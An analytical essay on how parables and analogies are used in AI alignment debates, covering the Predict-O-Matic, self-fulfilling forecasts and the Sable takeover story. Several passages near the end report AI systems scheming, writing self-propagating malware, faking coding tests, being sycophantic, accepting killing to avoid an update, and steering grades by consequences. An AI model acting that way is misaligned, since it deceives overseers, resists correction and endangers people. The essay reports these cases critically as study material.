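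Later writers changed the story to make other points. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds more requirements for a Moon landing, such as fuels that don't explode on the launch pad and materials that survive extreme heat. Some of its examples come from the Space Shuttle, which never left Earth orbit. The essay argues that someone in the year 1400 who had to reach the Moon would first have to invent systematic science. The moral is that alignment may need engineering as well as theory, but the essay never says what the fuel or the heat shield stands for. One commenter couldn't tell which parts corresponded to what and understood the analogy less after reading the essay.

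Another variant begins in 1666, with an asteroid heading for England. Scholars study cannonballs and stones dropped from towers, while a man called Isaac calls for a general theory of "Throwability". Its author thinks this version makes Isaac's stubbornness incomprehensible, because more data about cannonballs can only help him. So the author retells it with Isaac worrying about "fluxions", a vague idea he got from cooling coffee and swinging pendulums. He fears that some fluxions are dangerous, but he won't specialise in coffee because it may be a very unusual case. He may be on the way to differential equations, or there may be nothing to find. This uncertainty makes Isaac a better picture of MIRI's position than Beth, since readers of the original know from the start that her work leads to Newton's physics.

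In 2022 a colleague reported that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI's research, felt their past alignment efforts had failed. Some researchers continued the old programmes, but the leadership thought these were producing results too slowly to matter before powerful AI arrived. This counts against the bet Beth defends, but it doesn't show that the dialogue explained the bet badly. Beth admits that it is hard to know in advance which questions will prove important.

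### A forecaster that shapes the world

Demski's "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" needs much less translation, because the story and the technical problem are both about a forecasting machine. The machine's makers set it up only to predict accurately, but it ends up interfering with the world. In *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere picks out four problems from the story.

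One technical problem in the Predict-O-Matic story is self-fulfilling predictions, forecasts that are accurate because announcing them changes the outcome. If the Predict-O-Matic says that stocks will rise, people buy them and the prices rise. Suppose a bank's customers read the forecasts. If the announced probability of a bank run is below 0.5, most of them stay calm, and the true probability is 0.2. If it is 0.5 or more, they hurry to withdraw their money, and the true probability is 0.95. So two forecasts, 0.2 and 0.95, are accurate once announced. Mathematicians call these fixed points, values that the world's reaction leaves unchanged.

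Now suppose the system picks whichever forecast has the lowest expected squared error. If it announces p and the true probability is then q, the expected error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This gives

- for 0.2: 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16
- for 0.95: 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475

so the system announces the run, and the bank probably fails.

The same calculation explains the second problem, pressure toward a predictable world. An accurate forecast of p has an expected error of p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A system choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts for accuracy alone will therefore choose the one closest to 0 or 1. The story's example is Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, described as "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The most predictable outcome can also be a good one. If calm customers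 brought the chance of a bank run down to 0.02, a forecast of 0.02 would have an expected error of only 0.0196, and the bank would be safe.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can create the opposite pressure by rewarding people who make unlikely events happen. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the bank fails costs 20 cents. Someone who buys these contracts and then starts a rumour that makes failure 95% likely can expect a profit of 75 cents on each. The story's examples of events people might cause for profit include assassinations and flooding the streets with jelly beans.

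The last problem is unwanted agency. The Predict-O-Matic develops a cluster of connections that plans strategically. The learning algorithm keeps the cluster because its information is useful, but the cluster uses some of its influence for its own purposes, which slightly reduces accuracy. One reader objected that this contradicts the rest of the story, in which everything goes wrong because the system is so good at minimizing error. But training can select only on overall results, so a part that helps a lot may survive even if it also does a little harm.

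### Does this happen?

Sempere looked for real cases, and the examples are uneven. In 2014, a widely reported forecast was that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 if nobody did anything more. The forecast defeated itself by helping to prompt the international response that prevented this. Confident forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 may have kept some of her supporters at home. James Comey, then director of the FBI, later acknowledged that expecting her to win influenced his decision to tell Congress, days before the vote, that he had reopened the investigation into her emails. It is hard to say how much the forecasts mattered. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), on prediction markets, warns that donors and the media respond to polls, debates and market prices all at once, and that existing studies have no good way to separate the effects.

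Sempere's example of paid-for surprises is a 2017 poll from an unknown firm that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. A political scientist who followed the case thought the motive was mainly mischief, and the poll affected the price far more than the election. Sempere illustrates the pressure toward predictability with governments that imposed permanent surnames to make people easier to tax and conscript, but gives no real-world example of unwanted agency.

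Predictive policing, which the philosophers Owen King and Mayli Mertens discuss in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (2023), is a closer match to the story. A program forecasts a high crime rate in some district, and the police send extra patrols there and so record more crime than they otherwise would have. King and Mertens point out that such a forecast produces no error signal, so nothing prompts people or machines to correct it. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices without ever updating on what they did. Many adapted to the predictions, which made the AI more accurate.

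All this shows that forecasts change outcomes. It doesn't show that a system trained for accuracy would learn to exploit the fact.

### Would training produce it?

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), posted two days after the parable, John Maxwell offered $100 to the first person who could crisply explain how a predictor with no special awareness of itself might go wrong. Such a system might know about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but would treat it like anything else in the world. Maxwell argued that it can't take its own forecast into account, because it hasn't made the forecast yet. A stock analyst may check whether a column will still be true after investors have read it, and rewrite it if not, but someone would have to build that extra step into the predictor.

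Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that training alone would make a predictor self-aware, because machine learning favours simple models. A predictor with enough data about itself would hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its picture of the world, and using one copy for both would be simpler. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger said that what matters is how simple the model is, not how simple the data is. They did not reach agreement.

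Lukas Finnveden asked a more useful question, whether the system's predictions can affect its training data. If its makers train it on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its forecasts can't change the answers, and Finnveden agreed that it would probably behave as Maxwell expected. If they instead publish its forecasts and train it on the errors once the outcomes are known, training can favour forecasts that make themselves come true. Maxwell said that this sounded more like reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, and was not the design in question. Finnveden worried that a company might train its system this way and think it was doing ordinary prediction.

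Vanessa Kosoy showed in the same discussion that a predictor could settle on a self-fulfilling forecast without searching for one or modelling the effects of its forecasts. Suppose that when it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B the other 1%, but when it predicts B, B always happens. The predictor treats each outcome as having a fixed probability, and makes its predictions at random in those proportions. If it predicts B a fraction x of the time, B happens a fraction x + 0.01(1 − x) of the time, which is slightly more than x whenever x is below 1. So it keeps revising x upward, and ends up predicting B, the more reliable of the two outcomes, every time.

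Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019), described another way a predictor could come to make self-fulfilling prophecies. It might learn that the Predict-O-Matic's forecasts always come true and, to keep its picture of the future consistent, revise any forecast that would become false once announced. It would keep revising until it reached a fixed point, a forecast that would still come true after being announced.

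A year after the parable, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested part of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both centred on zero, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's variance from the error at the next step, so it lowers the total expected error over the two steps whenever that variance is above 0.25.

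With ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little at a time to reduce its current error, the learner did not use the trick. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The learners now often used the trick, although the measure of error had not changed. Finnveden's distinction is therefore necessary but not quite sufficient. The learner's predictions affected its later data in both versions, but only the outer loop selected learners for the consequences of their predictions. Krueger and colleagues prevented the problem here by moving learners between copies of the environment, but this did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender.

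### From a story to conditions

Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues worked out the general theory in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives forecasters who can't affect the outcome their best expected score when they report what they believe. They proved that when forecasts do affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not accurate. In their bank example, if the newspaper's AI announces a probability p of a run, the chance of a run becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate. Announcing 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09. Announcing that a run is certain has an expected squared error of only 0.054, although the true probability is then 94.6%, so a system that optimized only its score would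 exaggerate.

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe training that avoids this by holding the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast to fit them. In the simpler bank example above, if a system trained this way starts with a forecast of 0.3, runs happen 20% of the time and the forecast moves to 0.2. If it starts at 0.6, the forecast moves to 0.95. Both forecasts end up accurate, and neither was selected because its outcome scores better, but the second still leaves the bank with a 95% chance of a run.

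*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that an accurate forecast may not exist. For example, a regulator might step in when the system warns of a bank run, so that the probability of a run is 0.95 if the forecast is below 0.5 and 0.2 if it is 0.5 or higher. Any probability the system announces would then be wrong.

When several forecasts would each prove accurate if announced, something has to choose between them. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), Jobst Heitzig proposes taking that choice away from the system by having it report a set of probabilities according to a rule fixed in advance. In his example, a startup's chance of success would be 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 if the system announced that number. One version of the rule gives a set that includes 0.1 but excludes 0.8 and 0.9, because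 the startup's chance without any forecast is 0.4, which is too low to rise to either. Another version treats all three alike and reports the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to help an investor much.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turn a distinction close to Finnveden's into a design requirement. They want to train a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that its published answers never feed back into its training. They also rule out using the results of those answers to select future predictors, which would exclude an outer loop like the one in Krueger's experiment. A company that kept whichever version had the best record in deployment would break this rule, even if it trained every version on old data. Bengio and colleagues prove that dangerous predictors are unlikely to emerge when both rules are followed,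 given assumptions about training and about how rare such predictors are to begin with.

A developer worried about the Predict-O-Matic can now check whether a system's forecasts affect what they predict, whether more than one forecast would come true, and whether anything in training or in the choice of versions rewards the results. "The Rocket Alignment Problem" has led to more analogies, involving rockets, an asteroid and coffee, but not to a test of this kind. Beth, its main advocate for the research, is defending a research programme, and the only way to find out whether her work on cannonballs would help anyone reach the Moon is to do the research.

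## Judging whether the story has replaced the argument

A story can have a clear point, sound premises and a complete mapping, and readers may still treat its events as evidence. Yudkowsky warned about this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), before he published the pebble-sorters. He complains that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people first mentioned the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nobody thought the films were true, but people would ask whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if they were asking about a real war on Alpha Centauri.

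Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone argued that brain-computer interfaces wouldn't make people much cleverer, because the most advanced traveller in a Vernor Vinge novel didn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the traveller had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. The novel was at most weak evidence of what Vinge expected, since Vinge also had to consider the plot.

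One problem is that a novelist can't leave details uncertain. In Yudkowsky's parody, the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. A real novelist has to choose one, and make similar choices throughout the story, so the story accumulates details without any evidence for them.

A film also determines which possibility people discuss. Suppose a scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2^100, and each bit of evidence doubles the odds. After 98 bits the odds are 1 to 4, and seven more bits make them 32 to 1 in favour. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped gathering that evidence.

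A reader can test a parable by taking the story away and seeing what reasons are left. The argument about Biko's machine passes, because it concerns what a fixed utility function implies, and anyone can check it without believing in Pebblesorters. Yudkowsky's fiction doesn't always pass this test so easily. One reader of a later dialogue, which he says is best taken as nonfiction in a fictional frame, accused him of generalizing from fictional evidence, on the grounds that the plot made one side's refutations look stronger than they were.

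### A chimpanzee or a golden retriever

Barnett's 2024 complaint is similar to the one about Hollywood, but it concerns comparisons that people worried about AI choose deliberately, including alien species, octopuses, engineered viruses and the summoning of demons. He thinks listeners consistently mistake these for arguments, and that speakers often mean them as arguments. Even when speakers don't, the comparisons can leave the audience with a detailed and false picture of how AIs work.

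Barnett also thinks people pick the comparisons that suit them. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, on a podcast, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but attack you violently when grown. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a friendly-looking creature could turn out to be dangerous, but anyone who claims that an AI is likely to be dangerous has to explain why it resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog.

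Another popular comparison is with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes but produced a species that uses contraception. Barnett cites Quintin Pope's objection that each modern person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so modern people are not ancestral people moved to a new environment. On this view, the comparison shows what happens when you train a new copy of a system on different data, not what a trained system does when its situation changes. Barnett suggests comparing AI training with learning within a single lifetime instead.

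One reader replied that Barnett was relying on metaphor as well. Barnett had called his own forecast, in which AIs grow up inside human society and fill human-shaped jobs, a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. The reader asked why a straight line should be a safer guide than a comparison with other minds. Barnett had, however, labelled this forecast as a picture and not an argument. Another reader thought that few people can follow abstract reasoning without something concrete, so giving up analogies would lose the debate. This reader suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible competing analogy and explaining where AI falls between them.

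That seems right, provided the rival is fair. On the podcast, Cotra and the host did discuss Google Maps as an alternative to the chimpanzee analogy, but Barnett objected that hardly any informed optimist thinks AI is like Google Maps. A writer who wants a fair pairing could ask an opponent to pick the second analogy.

Some analogies don't need to be compared with a rival analogy, because they serve only as counterexamples. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* suggests mentioning cigarettes to an optimist who doubts that any technology could do more harm than good. One real example is enough to answer that doubt, whether or not AI resembles a cigarette.

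### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer uses fiction more cautiously than most. He wants to show that a superintelligence might have options we could never have thought of, which makes it hard to give sensible instructions even to an obedient one. A human author can't give an example of an option that no human could think of, so Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants, with the humans in the superintelligence's position and the ants in ours.

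| Memoir | What the humans do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies, and nobody thinks of investigating it |
| 2 | Whatever gives them the most satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies |
| 3 | The usual tasks, with science in their spare time | They identify a deadly fungus but don't act on what they know |
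| 4 | Give the ants information and nothing else | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| 5 | Act on their science, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop an antifungal |
| 6 | Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill the galaxy in defence of ants who can never leave Earth |
| 7 | What the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council has to guess, and there may be no right answer |

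Conitzer sets rival visions of alignment side by side, so readers can see how fixing one failure causes another. For instance, restricting the humans to actions that ants recognise is meant to prevent anteater farms, but it also rules out medicine.

But all seven memoirs depend on the same comparison. If people could understand what a superintelligence knows, given enough time and help, then we could learn little from the ants' helplessness in memoirs 3, 4 and 5. Conitzer discusses this. He considers AIs that are only somewhat cleverer than us, or that are dangerous because of their speed or one special ability, and suggests that many alignment researchers have such systems in mind. He also lists questions that the memoirs do not address, such as whether anyone could bring about these kinds of alignment. But he gives these other kinds of AI only a few paragraphs of ordinary prose, compared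 with seven memoirs for the ants, so most readers will probably remember the ants better.

### A book full of parables

The largest test so far is "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2025. They argue that any superintelligence built with anything like current methods will pursue strange goals of its own and kill everyone in the process. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the book's three parts follows a fictional AI called Sable.

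In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the book uses stories in place of evidence. They point to its main chapter on why AIs would end up with the wrong goals, which spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens watching the Earth and over 1,400 on an invented company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink. They say the chapter contains effectively no empirical research on whether real training produces alien motives. All three co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an obvious interest in the dispute, but anyone with a copy of the book can check the word counts.

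A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. It would be silly to answer such an argument by saying there is no empirical evidence yet. This is a good defence of logical arguments, but it doesn't justify using a parable in place of one of their steps.

The evolution comparison shows the difference. Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network. They conclude that training should control an AI's motives much more closely than evolution controlled ours. Another commenter replied that developers can influence those connections only through a simple measure of error and a rule for updating, both of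 which would easily fit into DNA. Neither argument depends on the ice cream and peacock examples, which the book uses to show how hard it would have been to predict evolution's results. They disagree about how precisely training shapes motives, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

Yudkowsky and Soares also offer real cases, mostly online. Their supplementary page *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists six. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and tried to write self-propagating malware. In a scenario Anthropic invented, nine of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update. In the other four cases, a model faked tests on coding tasks, a chatbot called itself MechaHitler, an update made ChatGPT sycophantic, and chatbots fed users' delusions.

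Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are rare and that humans, such as Hitler, show them too. But another commenter pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish goals would also be dangerous, so the motives needn't be alien to be a problem.

They also object to the supplement's claim that an AI's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals. By that reasoning, they say, a colleague who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office. This analogy is imperfect too, because companies train chatbots to sound friendly, and nobody has spent months adjusting the colleague's brain to make them bring cookies. A better reason to trust a chatbot would be that it behaves well in situations its makers did not train it for. Barnett and colleagues claim that it usually does, and the supplement's six cases are meant to show that it sometimes doesn't.

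### Why the authors wrote Sable

*Why did you pick this setup?*, another page of the book's supplement, defends the Sable story. It says the setup was chosen "because it's plausible and easy to write". (Yudkowsky has also given ease as a reason for writing fiction in general: 100,000 words of it can take him no more effort than 10,000 words of nonfiction.) The page grants that every detail is another chance to be wrong. It says the story is meant to tie the abstract arguments together and make the danger feel real, but the arguments in the book's first part "ultimately carry the case".

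They agree with their critics about what a story can prove. They say that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing, because readers would see how many different paths end in disaster. That would help a reader who can imagine only one path, but it wouldn't show that most real paths end badly, since the same two people would have chosen all the invented ones. They also invite sceptics to write a story in which things go well, and predict that the AI in it will be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Whether such an AI is unrealistic depends on the arguments in the book's first part, so comparing stories can't settle anything those arguments haven't already settled.

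Other choices were made partly for the plot. According to the supplement's question list, Galvanic is fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", and the takeover is especially slow and comprehensible. AI in Context changed a good deal in its 40-minute video version, as it explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It cut some plot points to save time and altered others to bring Sable closer to existing models. In the book, for example, Sable can reason in raw numerical vectors instead of words. This matters to anyone relying on the story, because people can check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble if it thinks in words.

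Independent reviewers disagreed about how much the arguments establish without the stories. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. Her strongest example is fast takeoff, the idea that AI will quickly jump from below human level to far above it. Fast takeoff plays a major role in Sable's story, but it gets two sentences in the introduction and the book never defends it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it. Collier thinks they do, because if progress is gradual, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right.

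If she is correct, the story has replaced the argument here. After reading how Sable outgrows its makers, readers may feel they have already seen why it would happen so fast.

Andrew Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, was able to extract an argument from the book. It holds that AIs will develop preferences, that these will differ from ours, that the AIs will try to remove us, that they will succeed, and that we can't learn to prevent this by trial and error. All five claims have to be true for the argument to work, and Miller thinks the first is the weak one. The book relies on an analogy with a self-driving taxi to support it. According to the book, a taxi that can find its way anywhere, and not just along a memorised route in one city, must in some sense want to arrive. Miller replies that a chess program defends its queen without wanting anything. An adventurer makes the same point in the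 parable about a djinn that opens the review, observing that a key opens a lock without desiring to.

*Lawfare*'s review also calls the central thesis unproven. It leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system.

### Taking out the dragons

The dragons make a good exercise because they are so vivid. One objection to the book is that AI may improve slowly, which would give people time to adapt. According to Barnett and colleagues, the book's authors reply that if you enslave unfriendly dragons, it hardly matters how fast they grow, because once mature "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you".

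Another page of the supplement, *What if AI is developed only slowly, and it slowly integrates with society?*, makes the same case without dragons:

1. Even if progress is slow, AIs will keep improving, and people can't improve themselves indefinitely to keep up.
2. So more and more power will go to AIs, until some group of them could take the planet's resources.
3. If nothing in that group deeply cares about people, the future will go badly for us.
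4. So slow progress does not make us safe by itself.

This argument is reasonable and its conclusion is modest. It leaves open whether slow progress would give people time to build AIs that do care. The story seems to settle that question, because its dragons are unfriendly from the start and nothing their keepers do changes them. If the keepers had wolves instead, they could breed from the gentlest over many generations, as people did to produce golden retrievers.

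The argument therefore depends on the dragons' temperament being fixed, and the image introduces this premise without support. A defender of the parable could reply that no dog ever became powerful enough to rule its breeders. The case for pessimism rests mainly on the possibility that nobody will get a second try.

Barnett and colleagues object, weakly, that dragons don't exist, so nobody can know whether it matters how fast they mature. That would rule out nearly every thought experiment, including their own about engineers making humans cleverer over many generations. Their stronger objection is that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and patched problems. They expect AIs to spend a long time powerful enough to resist control in some situations but not in others, so that people can keep finding and fixing faults. The two sides should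 be arguing about whether those fixes would still hold in a far more capable system, which comparisons to dragons or dogs can't settle.

### What real cases can do

When Yudkowsky wrote his parable about pebbles, nobody had an AI whose motives they could study. Writers can now test many models, and a test result can change a critic's mind in a way another parable would not.

Miller reposted the review on *Changing Lanes* in 2026 with a note on a new Anthropic report. According to the note, Anthropic had models grade transcripts and told them that a bad mark would get the author "punished". The models gave good marks about 74% of the time. When they graded the same transcripts with no memory of the first exercise, and were told that good marks would bring the punishment, they gave good marks only 3% of the time. Miller concluded that the models were steering by expected consequences, which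 is "not yet a goal" but a gesture toward one, and moved somewhat closer to the book's view.

This result bears directly on the claim that Miller had found weakest, but it falls short of showing that a model would resist being switched off or having its goals changed. It also doesn't support the book's next claim, that an AI's preferences will be alien, because wanting to spare someone a punishment is very human. The result makes one step of the book's argument more plausible but fits poorly with another, which a reader can notice only by considering the steps separately.

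Real cases can also be partly staged for effect. Anthropic's well-known blackmail test put a model in an invented situation. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, from an interview with Gideon Lewis-Kraus, as saying that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" that would be visceral enough to affect them. The researchers wrote the situation but not the model's response, so the test, unlike a parable, could have come out differently. Anyone who retells it should still say that the situation was staged and how often the model misbehaved.

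### What readers do with a story

Psychologists have studied whether people apply a story's lesson to a new problem. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, because a large force would set off mines on the roads.

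In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, about one student in ten found the answer without a story. Between roughly a fifth and two-fifths found it after reading about the general, depending on the experiment, and about three-quarters or more found it once the researchers told them that the story might help. Most of the students could use the analogy, but most didn't think of it without a hint. A writer who leaves readers to work out the technical point of a parable is asking them to make that kind of connection unprompted.

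Readers can accept a story's picture of the world more easily when they are absorbed in it. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall, and used a 15-item questionnaire to measure how absorbed each reader was. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to the story's, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have, and marked fewer passages as ringing false. Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, so some of these readers may already have been inclined to agree with the story.

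Telling people that the story was fiction made no detectable difference to how much it influenced them. Yudkowsky had similarly noticed that people brought up the nuclear war in the Terminator films as though it were a precedent, even though nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the films gave for it.
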